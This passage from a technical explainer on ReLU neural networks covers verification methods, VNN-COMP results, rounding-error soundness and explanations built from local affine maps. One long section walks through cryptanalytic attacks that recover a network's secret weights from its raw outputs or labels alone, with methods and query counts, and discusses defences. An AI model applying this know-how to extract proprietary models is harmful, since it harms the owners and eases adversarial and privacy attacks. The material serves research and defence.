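h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ is 0, the first and third conditions make h zero, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If δ is 1, the second and fourth conditions make h equal to z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. So δ is the neuron's mask entry. Stable neurons don't need a δ. Together with the linear equations between layers and the negation of the property, these conditions form a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. If this program has no solution, the property holds.

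Chung and Kousik (2025) use a similar encoding to repair unsafe networks in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*. One mixed-integer program finds the smallest factor r by which the input set must be scaled for its outputs to reach an unsafe region. The network is safe exactly when r is greater than 1, so training tries to increase r. They report that the method is effective for networks with up to 240 neurons, far smaller than an ordinary image classifier.

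### A fractional mask entry

A mixed-integer program becomes an ordinary linear program if δ can be any number between 0 and 1. This *relaxation* allows everything the network can do and some things it can't. For example, the preactivation of g₂ has bounds −2.6 and 0.6. If it is −1, the true output is 0, but δ = ½ would allow any output up to 0.3.

Gokavarapu shows that the permitted pairs (z, h) fill the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Its upper side gives the bound

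h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The slope u/(u − l), a fraction between 0 and 1, replaces the neuron's mask entry, and the constant term is −ul/(u − l). For g₂, the slope is 0.6/3.2 = 0.1875 and the constant is 0.4875.

The output subtracts the ReLU of g₂, so an upper bound on that ReLU gives a lower bound on the output. We put 0.1875 in the second layer's mask and multiply the matrices as usual:

W₃ · diag(1, 0.1875) · W₂W₁ = (0, 2) − 0.1875 · (3, −1) = (−0.5625, 2.1875).

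With the offset, the output is at least −0.5625x₁ + 2.1875x₂ − 1.8 everywhere on the box. This single affine function is lowest at (3.9, 2.1), where it equals 0.6, the same answer the two-case split gave.

The answer is exact because the upper line meets the ReLU at z = l and z = u, and g₂ reaches its upper bound of 0.6 at the corner where the output is lowest. The output is still lowest at that corner as the box grows, so the relaxation proves the property for every half-width below 0.5, the true l-infinity robustness radius. Interval arithmetic proves it only below 0.3.

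The relaxed proof fails if we change the output weights from (1, −1) to (−1, −1) and the output bias from −4 to 7. The property is still true, because the lowest output on the box is 0.2, at (3.9, 2.9). At that point g₂ has a preactivation of −0.2 and outputs 0, but the line allows it to output 0.45, which lowers the relaxed bound to −0.25. Splitting on g₂ restores the proof, because the lower bound is 0.2 with g₂ off and 0.6 with it on.

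A relaxation therefore loses accuracy when the worst input puts an unstable neuron between its bounds, and the error is largest at z = 0. In a deep network, errors in early layers also widen the bounds on later neurons, which makes their triangles larger. Because each triangle covers only one neuron, the relaxation can also combine neuron outputs that no single input produces.

### From Fast-Lin to α,β-CROWN

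Solving a linear program over all these triangles is slow for a large network. *Bound propagation* instead chooses one line above and one line below each unstable ReLU, then works backward from the output, replacing each neuron with whichever line keeps the bound valid. The result is an affine function of the input, and its lowest value on a box can be computed with one sum. Most of the calculation is matrix products, so it runs well on graphics processors.

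The upper line is always the upper side of the triangle, but any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. Fast-Lin (2018) gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN (2018) uses slope 0 if the neuron's range extends further below zero than above it, and slope 1 otherwise. α-CROWN adjusts the slope of each neuron's lower line by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible.

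In the original example network, the choice of slope affects the upper bound on the output over the same box. Replacing the ReLU of g₂ with αg₂ gives a bound of 2.8 + 2.6α. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.1875 gives 3.29, and a slope of 1 would give 5.4. CROWN's slope of 0 gives 2.8, the true maximum.

These bounds become exact when we combine them with *branch and bound*, which splits only the cases that a bound can't settle:

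1. Compute a lower bound on the output for the current case.
2. If the bound is positive, the case is finished.
3. Otherwise, search for an input that actually violates the property, and stop if there is one.
4. If the search finds nothing, pick an unstable neuron, make one case with it on and one with it off, and return to step 1 for each.

The property holds if it is proved in every case. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is affine on a polytope and a linear program gives the exact answer, so the method is complete. With k unstable neurons at the start, it can finish long before it reaches 2ᵏ cases. For networks with few inputs, a verifier can instead divide the input box into smaller boxes, on which fewer neurons are unstable.

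Each split adds a condition that plain bound propagation over the box does not use. In the modified network, the output is 15 − 3x₁ − x₂ when g₂ is on. The minimum of this expression over the whole box is 0.4, but it occurs at (3.9, 2.9), where g₂ is off. To use the condition g₂ ≥ 0, we can subtract βg₂ from the expression for some β ≥ 0. This never raises its value where g₂ is on, so the new minimum over the box is still a valid lower bound for this case. With β = 1, the expression becomes 24 − 6x₁ and the bound rises to 0.6, the exact minimum for this case. β-CROWN builds such multipliers into bound propagation.

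The program α,β-CROWN combines these methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also tightens the relaxation with extra linear inequalities called *cutting planes*, and switches to mixed-integer programs for some smaller networks. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, borrows from logical solvers and uses contradictions to learn which combinations of switches to avoid. Splitting only where necessary isn't always faster than listing regions, as when Hyperlyve quickly found the robot arm's single faulty region.

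### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, its main track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 *instances*, each a network, a property and a time limit. The smallest networks, which encode logical formulas, had about 100 parameters, and the largest, the image classifier VGGNet16, had 138 million. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The table shows the top four of the thirteen tools, and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

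| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

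SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once, without splitting any cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The next table compares the two tools on individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
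|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 139 | 54 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 418 | 161 |
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 150 | 121 | 120 |
| Relusplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 | 120 | 120 | 96 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 127 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

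A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGGNet16, where some properties let only a single pixel change, but failed to solve a fifth of the instances for the much smaller CIFAR-100 networks. Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of the property described above. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Faster hardware accounts for some of the speedup.

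These percentages don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary question, because benchmark proposers select difficult instances. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that basic CROWN could verify, which helps to explain SuperSimple's score of zero. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks, including CIFAR-100.

In a less selective test, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained with recent methods for certifiable robustness. The test used 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network. One CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66% against l-infinity changes of up to 2/255. The regularised CIFAR-10 network that Croce and colleagues trained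 in 2019 classified 65% correctly, with about 46% certified at the same radius.

The competition checks counterexamples by running the network on them, but it doesn't check proofs. If a tool reports that a property holds, the result counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, earned points for 204 such results although it only samples inputs and optimises from there, which its author acknowledges is not a proof. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported verifying all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. The benchmark excluded most images with known counterexamples, which made false results hard to expose, so the competition doesn't establish whether ACT's results are all correct.

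### Rounding errors and certificates

The proofs described so far assume exact real numbers, but computers usually use *floating-point* numbers, which have limited precision. For example, the true l2 robustness radius at (3.5, 2.5) is 1/√2, but the nearest number in the usual 64-bit format is about 5 · 10⁻¹⁷ larger. A program that returns this number certifies a ball that extends slightly past the decision boundary.

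*Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) shows that such errors can invalidate certificates in practice. The researchers searched within the certified radius for inputs that changed the class, which a valid certificate rules out. When they measured distances in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they found such inputs in over 50% of cases for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network. The rates were lower, but still above zero, when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance.

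Certificates failed even for linear classifiers, whose exact radius is just the distance to a hyperplane. The neural network's certificate also failed, although it was conservative. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't a reliable solution, because the errors ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, depending on the data and the number of operations, and some violations remained after a reduction of 0.1.

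Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic with *sound rounding* to account for rounding errors. The program replaces each number with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation. The true radius lies between the ends of the final interval, and the program reports the lower end.

Verifiers have dealt with floating-point error in different ways. Reluplex measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In 2025, PyRAT's developers entered it in competition on a machine without a graphics processor and claimed floating-point soundness. In 2026, they used a machine with one and limited the claim to calculations on the main processor.

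Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Now a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output misses the required range by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

Another solution is to let the solver make rounding errors, then check its result in exact fractions. Gokavarapu proposes that a verifier output a *certificate* for each step, which is a list of nonnegative multipliers for the linear inequalities it used. To check a bound, a separate program multiplies the inequalities by these numbers, adds them up and compares the sum with the claimed bound. To prove that a case is impossible, the program must get a contradiction from the sum, such as 0 ≤ −1. By Farkas' lemma,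 every system of linear inequalities without a solution has such a certificate.

For the original example network on the box, the relaxed bound in fractions is

y ≥ −(9/16)x₁ + (35/16)x₂ − 9/5.

Multiplying x₁ ≤ 39/10 by 9/16 and x₂ ≥ 21/10 by 35/16, then adding the results to this inequality, gives y ≥ 3/5. Anyone can check the calculation without trusting the program that found the multipliers. Gokavarapu also proves that showing a system with d variables has no solution never takes more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. But a proof by cases needs a certificate for every case, and there may be exponentially many cases.

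Exact certificates remove the solver's rounding errors, but they prove a statement about the network in real arithmetic. The deployed program rounds its calculations, and its output can depend on the hardware and the order of additions. This hardly matters if the network is small and the proved margin is as large as 3/5. For an input very close to a decision boundary, the proof also needs a bound on the deployed program's rounding error.

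## What can an outsider learn about the weights from the regions?

The methods described so far start from a network's weights, but someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can still observe the affine pieces and find where they meet. For many ReLU networks, this is enough to determine the weights, apart from the order and scale of the neurons. Owners keep weights secret because training is expensive and because anyone with the weights can more easily construct adversarial perturbations or recover private training data (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*).

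### The change across a facet

The network's matrix in each region is BDₖVₖ, where B is the product of all the weights and masks after Dₖ. If two regions share a facet where only neuron j in layer k switches, from off in the first region to on in the second, then B and Vₖ are the same in both regions, and one diagonal entry of Dₖ changes from 0 to 1. The matrix therefore changes by uv, where u is column j of B and v is row j of Vₖ. For a network with one output, u is a single number, so the gradient changes by a multiple of v.

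The offset changes by uα, where α is the neuron's entry in aₖ. The output formula therefore changes by u(v·x + α), which is zero on the facet, as continuity requires.

In the example network, g₂ switches on when the input crosses from region 1110 to region 1111, and the gradient changes from (0, 2) to (−3, 3). The difference, (−3, 1), is the row of g₂, (3, −1), multiplied by −1, the weight from g₂ to the output. The offset changes from −3 to 6, and the difference, 9, is the constant term of g₂, −9, multiplied by the same weight.

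An outsider can measure this change from outputs alone. If x is on the facet and δ is a small move, then

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x) = u|v·δ|,

because the affine parts cancel and the neuron is on for at most one of the two moves. At (4, 3), the moves (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) give −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The first two values show that the entries of v have sizes in the ratio 3 to 1. The third shows that they have opposite signs, since otherwise it would be −0.4. Seven queries are therefore enough to find that v is a multiple of (3, −1).

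For a first-layer neuron, v is the neuron's list of weights. To find the weights of a later neuron, the outsider first needs to know the layers before it. Here h₁ and h₂ have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and (3, −1) = 1 · (1, 1) + 2 · (1, −1), so the weights of g₂ are in the ratio 1 to 2. If we take the weights to be 1 and 2, we can find the bias from any point on the facet. At (4, 3), h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 1, so 6 + 2 · 1 + b = 0 and b = −8.

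The kink doesn't show on which side the neuron is on. Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, reversing the signs of a neuron's weights and bias changes its output only by an affine function, and the kink stays the same. The gradients can settle the question. In terms of the rows of g₁ and g₂, the gradient in region 1110 is

(0, 2) = 1 · (0, 2) + 0 · (3, −1),

and in region 1111 it is

(−3, 3) = 1 · (0, 2) − 1 · (3, −1).

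Only the second includes the row of g₂, so g₂ is on in region 1111. This works because the two rows are linearly independent. If a layer has too many neurons for its rows to be independent, several combinations give the same gradient, and finding the signs becomes much harder.

### What the function determines

Two changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, so no outsider can detect them. One is renumbering the neurons in a layer. The other is multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, the function would be the same if h₂ had the preactivation 10x₁ − 10x₂ and its weights into g₁ and g₂ were −0.1 and 0.2 instead of −1 and 2.

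*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) gives conditions under which the borders between regions determine everything else. Where two neurons' bent hyperplanes cross, the one that bends there belongs to the later layer, and if neither bends, the neurons are in the same layer. The amount of bending determines the weight between the two neurons.

The theorem holds for almost all networks in which every activation region is also a linear region and the bent hyperplanes of any two connected neurons intersect. The example network meets neither condition, because it has ten activation regions but nine linear regions, and the bent hyperplane of g₁ never meets the line where h₂ switches. Even so, the change across the facet of g₁ is (0, 2) = 1 · (1, 1) − 1 · (1, −1), which gives both of g₁'s weights. The conditions are therefore not necessary for recovering weights.

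A network's parameters are *identifiable* if any other parameters that give the same function differ from them only by renumbering and rescaling neurons. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that an architecture has an open set of identifiable parameters if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. Earlier theorems needed further conditions on the widths, such as no layer being wider than the one before it.

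"Most" in the title refers to architectures, not to choices of weights. An open set has positive volume, so random weights have a positive chance of being identifiable, but the theorem doesn't give its size. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the same architecture could compute that function.

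The theorem also determines the maximum number of independent ways that small parameter changes can change the function. This maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one free scale. The example network's architecture has 15 parameters and 4 hidden neurons, so its maximum is 11.

### Extraction from raw outputs

If a network is identifiable, its complete function determines its weights, but an outsider can make only finitely many queries with limited precision. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

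Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compare recovering the weights to breaking a cipher by choosing the messages it encrypts. They assume the outsider knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives the raw output of a network that runs in 64-bit arithmetic. Their method searches along lines for kinks, computes second differences there, and works through the network one layer at a time. On a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters, it took under an hour and about 3 million queries. The recovered weights were accurate to about 10⁻⁹, while an earlier method left errors of about 0.3 on the same architecture.

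That classifier had only one hidden layer, and the deepest network in their experiments had three. The search for the signs was one obstacle, because it took exponential time in the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with polynomial-time methods. One solves a system of equations for the contributions to the gradient, as in the calculation for g₂ above. Another, for layers where that system has too many unknowns, makes a small change to the input, chosen to change the neuron's preactivation as much as possible. The output normally changes more when the neuron is on. Because other neurons also respond to the change in input, the method repeats this test at many kinks and takes a vote.

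They tested this on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters, and found the signs of all but ten neurons. But the experiment started with the correct weights up to sign and scale, so it wasn't a complete extraction. Foerster and colleagues later found that recovering those weights was the main obstacle in practice and kept both their own attack and the 2020 one from getting past the third layer.

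*Navigating the Deep* identifies two reasons for this. The first is that inactive neurons in earlier layers restrict the directions in which a later layer's inputs can move, so the measurements at one kink may fit many different rows. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of the kinks determined a unique row. The attack intersects the sets of possible rows from pairs of kinks that belong to the same neuron, which makes at least 90% of the kinks usable.

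The second problem is that a neuron in a deeper layer can look like one in the target layer. As long as the layers between them keep the same activation pattern, the deeper neuron's preactivation is an affine function of the target layer's inputs, as a target neuron's is. The attack filters out such neurons partly by checking whether their hyperplanes bend in places where the layers found so far wouldn't cause a bend.

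With these changes, the attack recovered networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons from queries alone. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, it found 99.9% of the weights that affect the output, but it had all the necessary weights for only 73% of inputs. The percentages differ because about 98% of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. With 16 neurons per layer, accumulated rounding errors stopped the attack at the seventh layer.

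These are percentages of the inputs in a box that extends 1,000 in each direction from the origin, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on actual images. Using such a large box also assumes that the network accepts any input.

### Extraction from labels alone

Many services return only the predicted class. The outsider then sees only the decision boundary. This boundary normally bends where it crosses a facet. In the example network, the boundary follows x₁ + x₂ = 3, then x₂ = 1.5, then x₁ − x₂ = 2. It bends at (1.5, 1.5), where h₂ switches, and at (3.5, 1.5), where g₂ switches.

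The direction of each piece of the boundary gives the local gradient only up to scale, so the outsider can't simply subtract one gradient from the other. But the bend between two pieces lies on the switching neuron's hyperplane. With d inputs, two flat pieces meet in a set of dimension d − 2, and several such sets from one neuron can determine its hyperplane. With two inputs, each set is a single point. The example network's boundary crosses the bent hyperplane of g₂ only once, so the labels don't determine that neuron's row.

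Labels also don't determine the scores, because adding the same affine function to every class's score, or multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, leaves every label unchanged.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented the first label-only attack that in theory recovers an equivalent network. It took several hours on one processor core for a network with 10⁵ parameters. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, however, the attack took exponential time, worked only for two classes, and had succeeded only on networks with up to four neurons. They proposed a polynomial-time method. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the number of queries this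 method needs can grow exponentially with depth, because it has to observe every neuron switching. It also proposes using kinks in the next layer to recover the weights of neurons that are always on.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. An earlier complete demonstration used an artificial network with orthogonal weights, which made the signs much easier to find.

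Their method for finding signs needs no extra queries. When a neuron is on, the gradient includes a multiple of its row, so the direction of the decision boundary tends to align more strongly with that row on the active side. The method compares this alignment on the two sides of many bends. In a separate test, which used exact measurements from a network with five layers of 128 neurons, it got 506 of 510 signs right using 50 bends per neuron. The earlier method, which walks along the boundary until a later neuron switches, got 337 right from the same bends.

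The table summarises the main experiments. The query counts for *Navigating the Deep* include the search for the signs.

| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Outputs used | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | Raw | 3 million | Output error below 4 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 20, 10 and 10 neurons | 1,110 | Raw | 230,000 | Output error about 9 · 10⁻⁸ |
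| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 of 256 | 1.2 million | Raw, with weights known up to sign and scale | 200 kinks per neuron, for signs only | All but ten signs |
| *Navigating the Deep* (CIFAR-10) | 8 of 8 | 25,000 | Raw | 930 million | Relative error up to 4 · 10⁻⁴ on 74% of inputs |
| *Navigating the Deep* (digits) | 8 of 8 | 6,800 | Raw | 300 million | Relative error up to 3 · 10⁻⁵ on 75% of inputs |
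| Ito and colleagues | 4 of 16 | 13,500 | Labels | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% and 100% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | 6 of 16 | 14,100 | Labels | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% and 99.7% of inputs |

The last two rows each cover one network trained on handwritten digits and one on Fashion MNIST. The test inputs were random noise instead of images, so agreement on real images may differ. The recovered weights are stronger evidence. Apart from neurons that were on for at most 1% of random inputs, the attack recovered every neuron, and after rescaling, each hidden neuron's list of weights was within 10⁻⁵ of the true one.

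Two networks can make the same predictions with different parameters, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extraction meets Distillation*, so matching labels alone would not show that their weights match.

### Limits and defences

Hiding the scores means extraction takes far more queries, but Ito and colleagues' results show that it doesn't protect small networks from an outsider who can make enough of them. At 1,000 queries per second, the 3 million queries of the 2020 attack take 50 minutes. The 106 billion label queries take more than three years, so a modest limit on queries would stop that attack unless the outsider could use many accounts. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes the step that groups bends by neuron faster, and reports an overall speedup of several orders of magnitude, including on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.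 This reduces the computation after the queries, so a limit on queries would still matter.

A label is an extreme form of rounding, which suggests that rounding the scores wouldn't hide the weights either. If the example network rounded its output to the nearest whole number, the second differences at (4, 3) would all be zero for moves of 0.1, because every output involved rounds to 3. But an outsider could search for inputs where the rounded output jumps from 2 to 3. The true output at those inputs is exactly 2.5. Each jump between whole numbers works like a decision boundary, and there are many of them.

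Random noise in the answers would also increase the number of queries needed. An outsider can average repeated answers, but reducing independent noise by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many queries. Returning the same noise each time for the same input would prevent this, though the outsider could still combine answers from nearby inputs. These arguments are theoretical, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, *Navigating the Deep*, and Ito and colleagues all assume precise computation, so their successes don't show how well an attack would work with noisy answers.

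Low precision inside the network is a different obstacle, because rounding in every layer disturbs the affine pieces. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that the existing query attacks don't apply to its convolutional networks, which are larger and use 16-bit arithmetic. Convolution alone wouldn't stop the attack by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who point out that it applies without changes because a convolutional layer is a special case of a fully connected one. Keeping the architecture secret may not remain a defence either, since *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the outsider knows it.

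Some weights are hard to find because the necessary neurons rarely switch at the right place. Consider a neuron with one input x and the preactivation

1 + w ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

where w is positive. It switches only at x = −1, where ReLU(x) is zero, so its kink gives no information about w. But w affects the neuron's output whenever x is positive. *Navigating the Deep* calls such weights *unreachable*. In tests that attacked each layer separately, doubling the number of kinks barely helped a network with eight of them. The share of inputs with all the necessary weights rose from 74.1% to 74.8%. In a wider network with no unreachable weights, it rose from 71% to 80%. Ito and colleagues overcome this limit by using kinks in the next layer.

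An owner could also accept only valid images. Many neurons might then never switch between on and off, and an outsider couldn't recover their individual weights. But this wouldn't protect the function on those images. Neurons that are always off don't affect the output there, and those that are always on only contribute an affine map, which the outsider can recover as a whole.

Changing the activation function can make extraction easier or harder. A leaky ReLU still passes on part of the signal when its neuron is off. In experiments by Biswas and colleagues, the attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of a leaky ReLU network, and none in the corresponding ReLU network. The attack had access to the network's gradients, hidden activations and parameters, so the experiments don't show what an attacker could recover from queries alone.

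A smooth activation removes the kinks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov acknowledge that this would prevent their attack, but the weights can still be identifiable. Fefferman proved in 1994 that, under certain conditions, the function of a tanh network determines its architecture and weights up to similar symmetries. Researchers are also working on practical attacks. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites a CRYPTO 2026 paper by Asselineau and colleagues on extracting deep networks with non-linear activations.

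## Can the local affine maps explain or correct a network's decisions?

The local affine map shows exactly how much each input contributes to a network's output. This is one kind of explanation for a decision that may be hard to understand from the weights alone. Fixing the masks also makes some errors easier to correct, because the output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change to that layer that gives the required answers.

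### Contributions and the offset

In a network with one output, the local affine map is v₁x₁ + … + v_d x_d + a. Each product vᵢxᵢ is the *contribution* of one input. At (3, 2), the output of the example network is

1 = 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 − 3.

The first input contributes 0, the second contributes 4, and the offset is −3. In a classifier with several outputs, subtracting one class's row and offset from another's gives the difference between their scores as the same kind of sum.

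A simple *saliency map* shows the gradient, usually as an image in which brighter pixels have larger weights. It leaves out the offset, which may decide the class. With the pattern 1011, the example network always outputs 6, and with 1100 it always outputs −4. The gradient is zero in both regions, so the saliency maps would be identical even though the classes differ.

The contributions depend on where we put the zero of each input. If we measured x₂ from 2 instead of 0, its contribution at (3, 2) would be 0 and the offset would be 1. In an image where black is 0, a black pixel contributes nothing, however large its weight. Comparing two inputs in the same region avoids this problem. The output rises from −3 at (2, 0) to 1 at (3, 2), and the whole increase of 4 comes from x₂.

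### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, a method that uses the local affine maps to explain a network's decisions. OpenBox runs each training example through the network, records the activation pattern, and computes one linear classifier for each new pattern. The weights of that classifier explain the decision for every example in the region. OpenBox also gives the weights in the region's nonredundant inequalities to explain why an example belongs to that region.

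The table shows the number of *occupied* regions, meaning those that contain at least one training example. The last column is for networks trained to have nonnegative and mostly zero weights. The images come from Fashion MNIST.

| Task | Training examples | Hidden neurons | Occupied regions | With constrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes of points in the plane | 20,000 | 22 | 266 | 41 |
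| Ankle boots and bags | 8,000 | 10 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 8,000 | 10 | 23 | 18 |

The constraint hardly affected test accuracy on the images, which stayed at 99.9% for boots and bags and fell from 86.8% to 86.7% for coats and pullovers. It also made the weights easier to interpret, so that they highlighted the collar of a coat, for example, instead of a clutter of pixels.

In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, one region held 98% of the training images. The linear classifier in that region was right on 89.4% of its images, and therefore on at least 88% of the whole training set. Ordinary logistic regression, also a linear classifier, reached 84.7%. Most of the network's advantage on the training images therefore came from finding a better linear classifier rather than from having several regions. Chu and colleagues instead see the concentration of images in one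 region as a "divide and conquer" strategy that sets a few difficult images aside.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. On 600 test images per task, LIME's probabilities often differed from the network's, while OpenBox's matched them, as follows from the algebra. Setting the most heavily weighted pixels to zero also changed the network's predictions more when the weights came from OpenBox than from LIME.

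However, similar images didn't always get the same explanation. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the image and its nearest neighbour different weights, even though these networks had only ten hidden neurons.

### Inequalities as explanations

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* proposes using the inequalities themselves as the explanation. To explain why the network chose a class, the method takes the inequalities for the input's region, adds the condition that this class has the highest score, and deletes any that are redundant. For (3, 2), the added condition is 2x₂ − 3 > 0, and three inequalities remain:

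x₂ > 1.5, x₁ > x₂, 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 9.

Every input that satisfies them is in the positive class.

A "why not" explanation is about a class the network didn't choose. If that class has the highest score somewhere in the same region, the explanation is the comparison between the two classes' scores. Otherwise, the method tries activation patterns that differ from the original in one neuron, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the other class has the highest score somewhere. The explanation then consists of the inequalities that distinguish the two regions. An earlier method, PICE, has to list all the regions first.

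This kind of explanation can be incomplete. For example, the output is −4 throughout the region containing (2.3, −0.8). Switching on g₁ leads to region 1110, where some outputs are positive, so the explanation for why the output isn't positive is that x₂ is at most −½. But raising x₂ to 0 crosses that boundary and the output is still −3. The region reached by switching the fewest neurons also may not contain the nearest input of the other class, which GeoCert's search finds.

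The paper suggests also describing a region by its corners, because they show the range of each input. For (3, 2), the three inequalities define a triangle with corners (1.5, 1.5), (3.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), so both inputs range from 1.5 to 4.5. The ranges are easier to read than the inequalities but not exact. The point (4.4, 1.6) is within both ranges, yet the network outputs −2.4 there.

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* is theoretical, with no tasks, experiments or network sizes. A "why" explanation needs only the redundancy tests for one region, while the search for a "why not" explanation can take exponential time. The explanations can also be too long, because each inequality may involve every input. The method is better suited to controllers with a few inputs than to image classifiers. The paper acknowledges that people may not find the explanations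 satisfying and calls for tests with real users.

### When the region is tiny

An exact map may explain very little if it holds only on a tiny region. At (3.5, 2.5), the example network's output is 0 · 3.5 + 2 · 2.5 − 3 = 2, and the zero weight on x₁ suggests that x₁ doesn't matter. That is true for small changes, but if x₁ increases by just over a third, g₂ switches on and the weight of x₁ becomes −3. At (4.5, 2.5), the output has fallen to 0.

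In larger networks, a region may contain only one example. Sattelberg and colleagues report that even in simple networks trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 1% of the images share a region with another image. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) reports 7,423 occupied regions for about 7,900 training examples in a network trained on credit data. In 98% of those regions, all the examples belonged to the same class, often because the region contained only one example. The researchers consider the local maps of regions with so few examples unreliable as explanations.

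Their remedy is to merge regions. It groups local maps that have similar coefficients and belong to nearby regions, then adds each small group to the nearest large one. Finally, it fits a new linear model to the training examples in each group. The table gives averages over 100 runs for the first four datasets and the result of one case study for the home loans. The *AUC* is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A higher AUC and a lower squared error are better.

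| Dataset | Measure on test data | Original network | After merging | Groups left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with one input | Squared error | 0.049 | 0.072 | 10.3 |
| Two concentric circles | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
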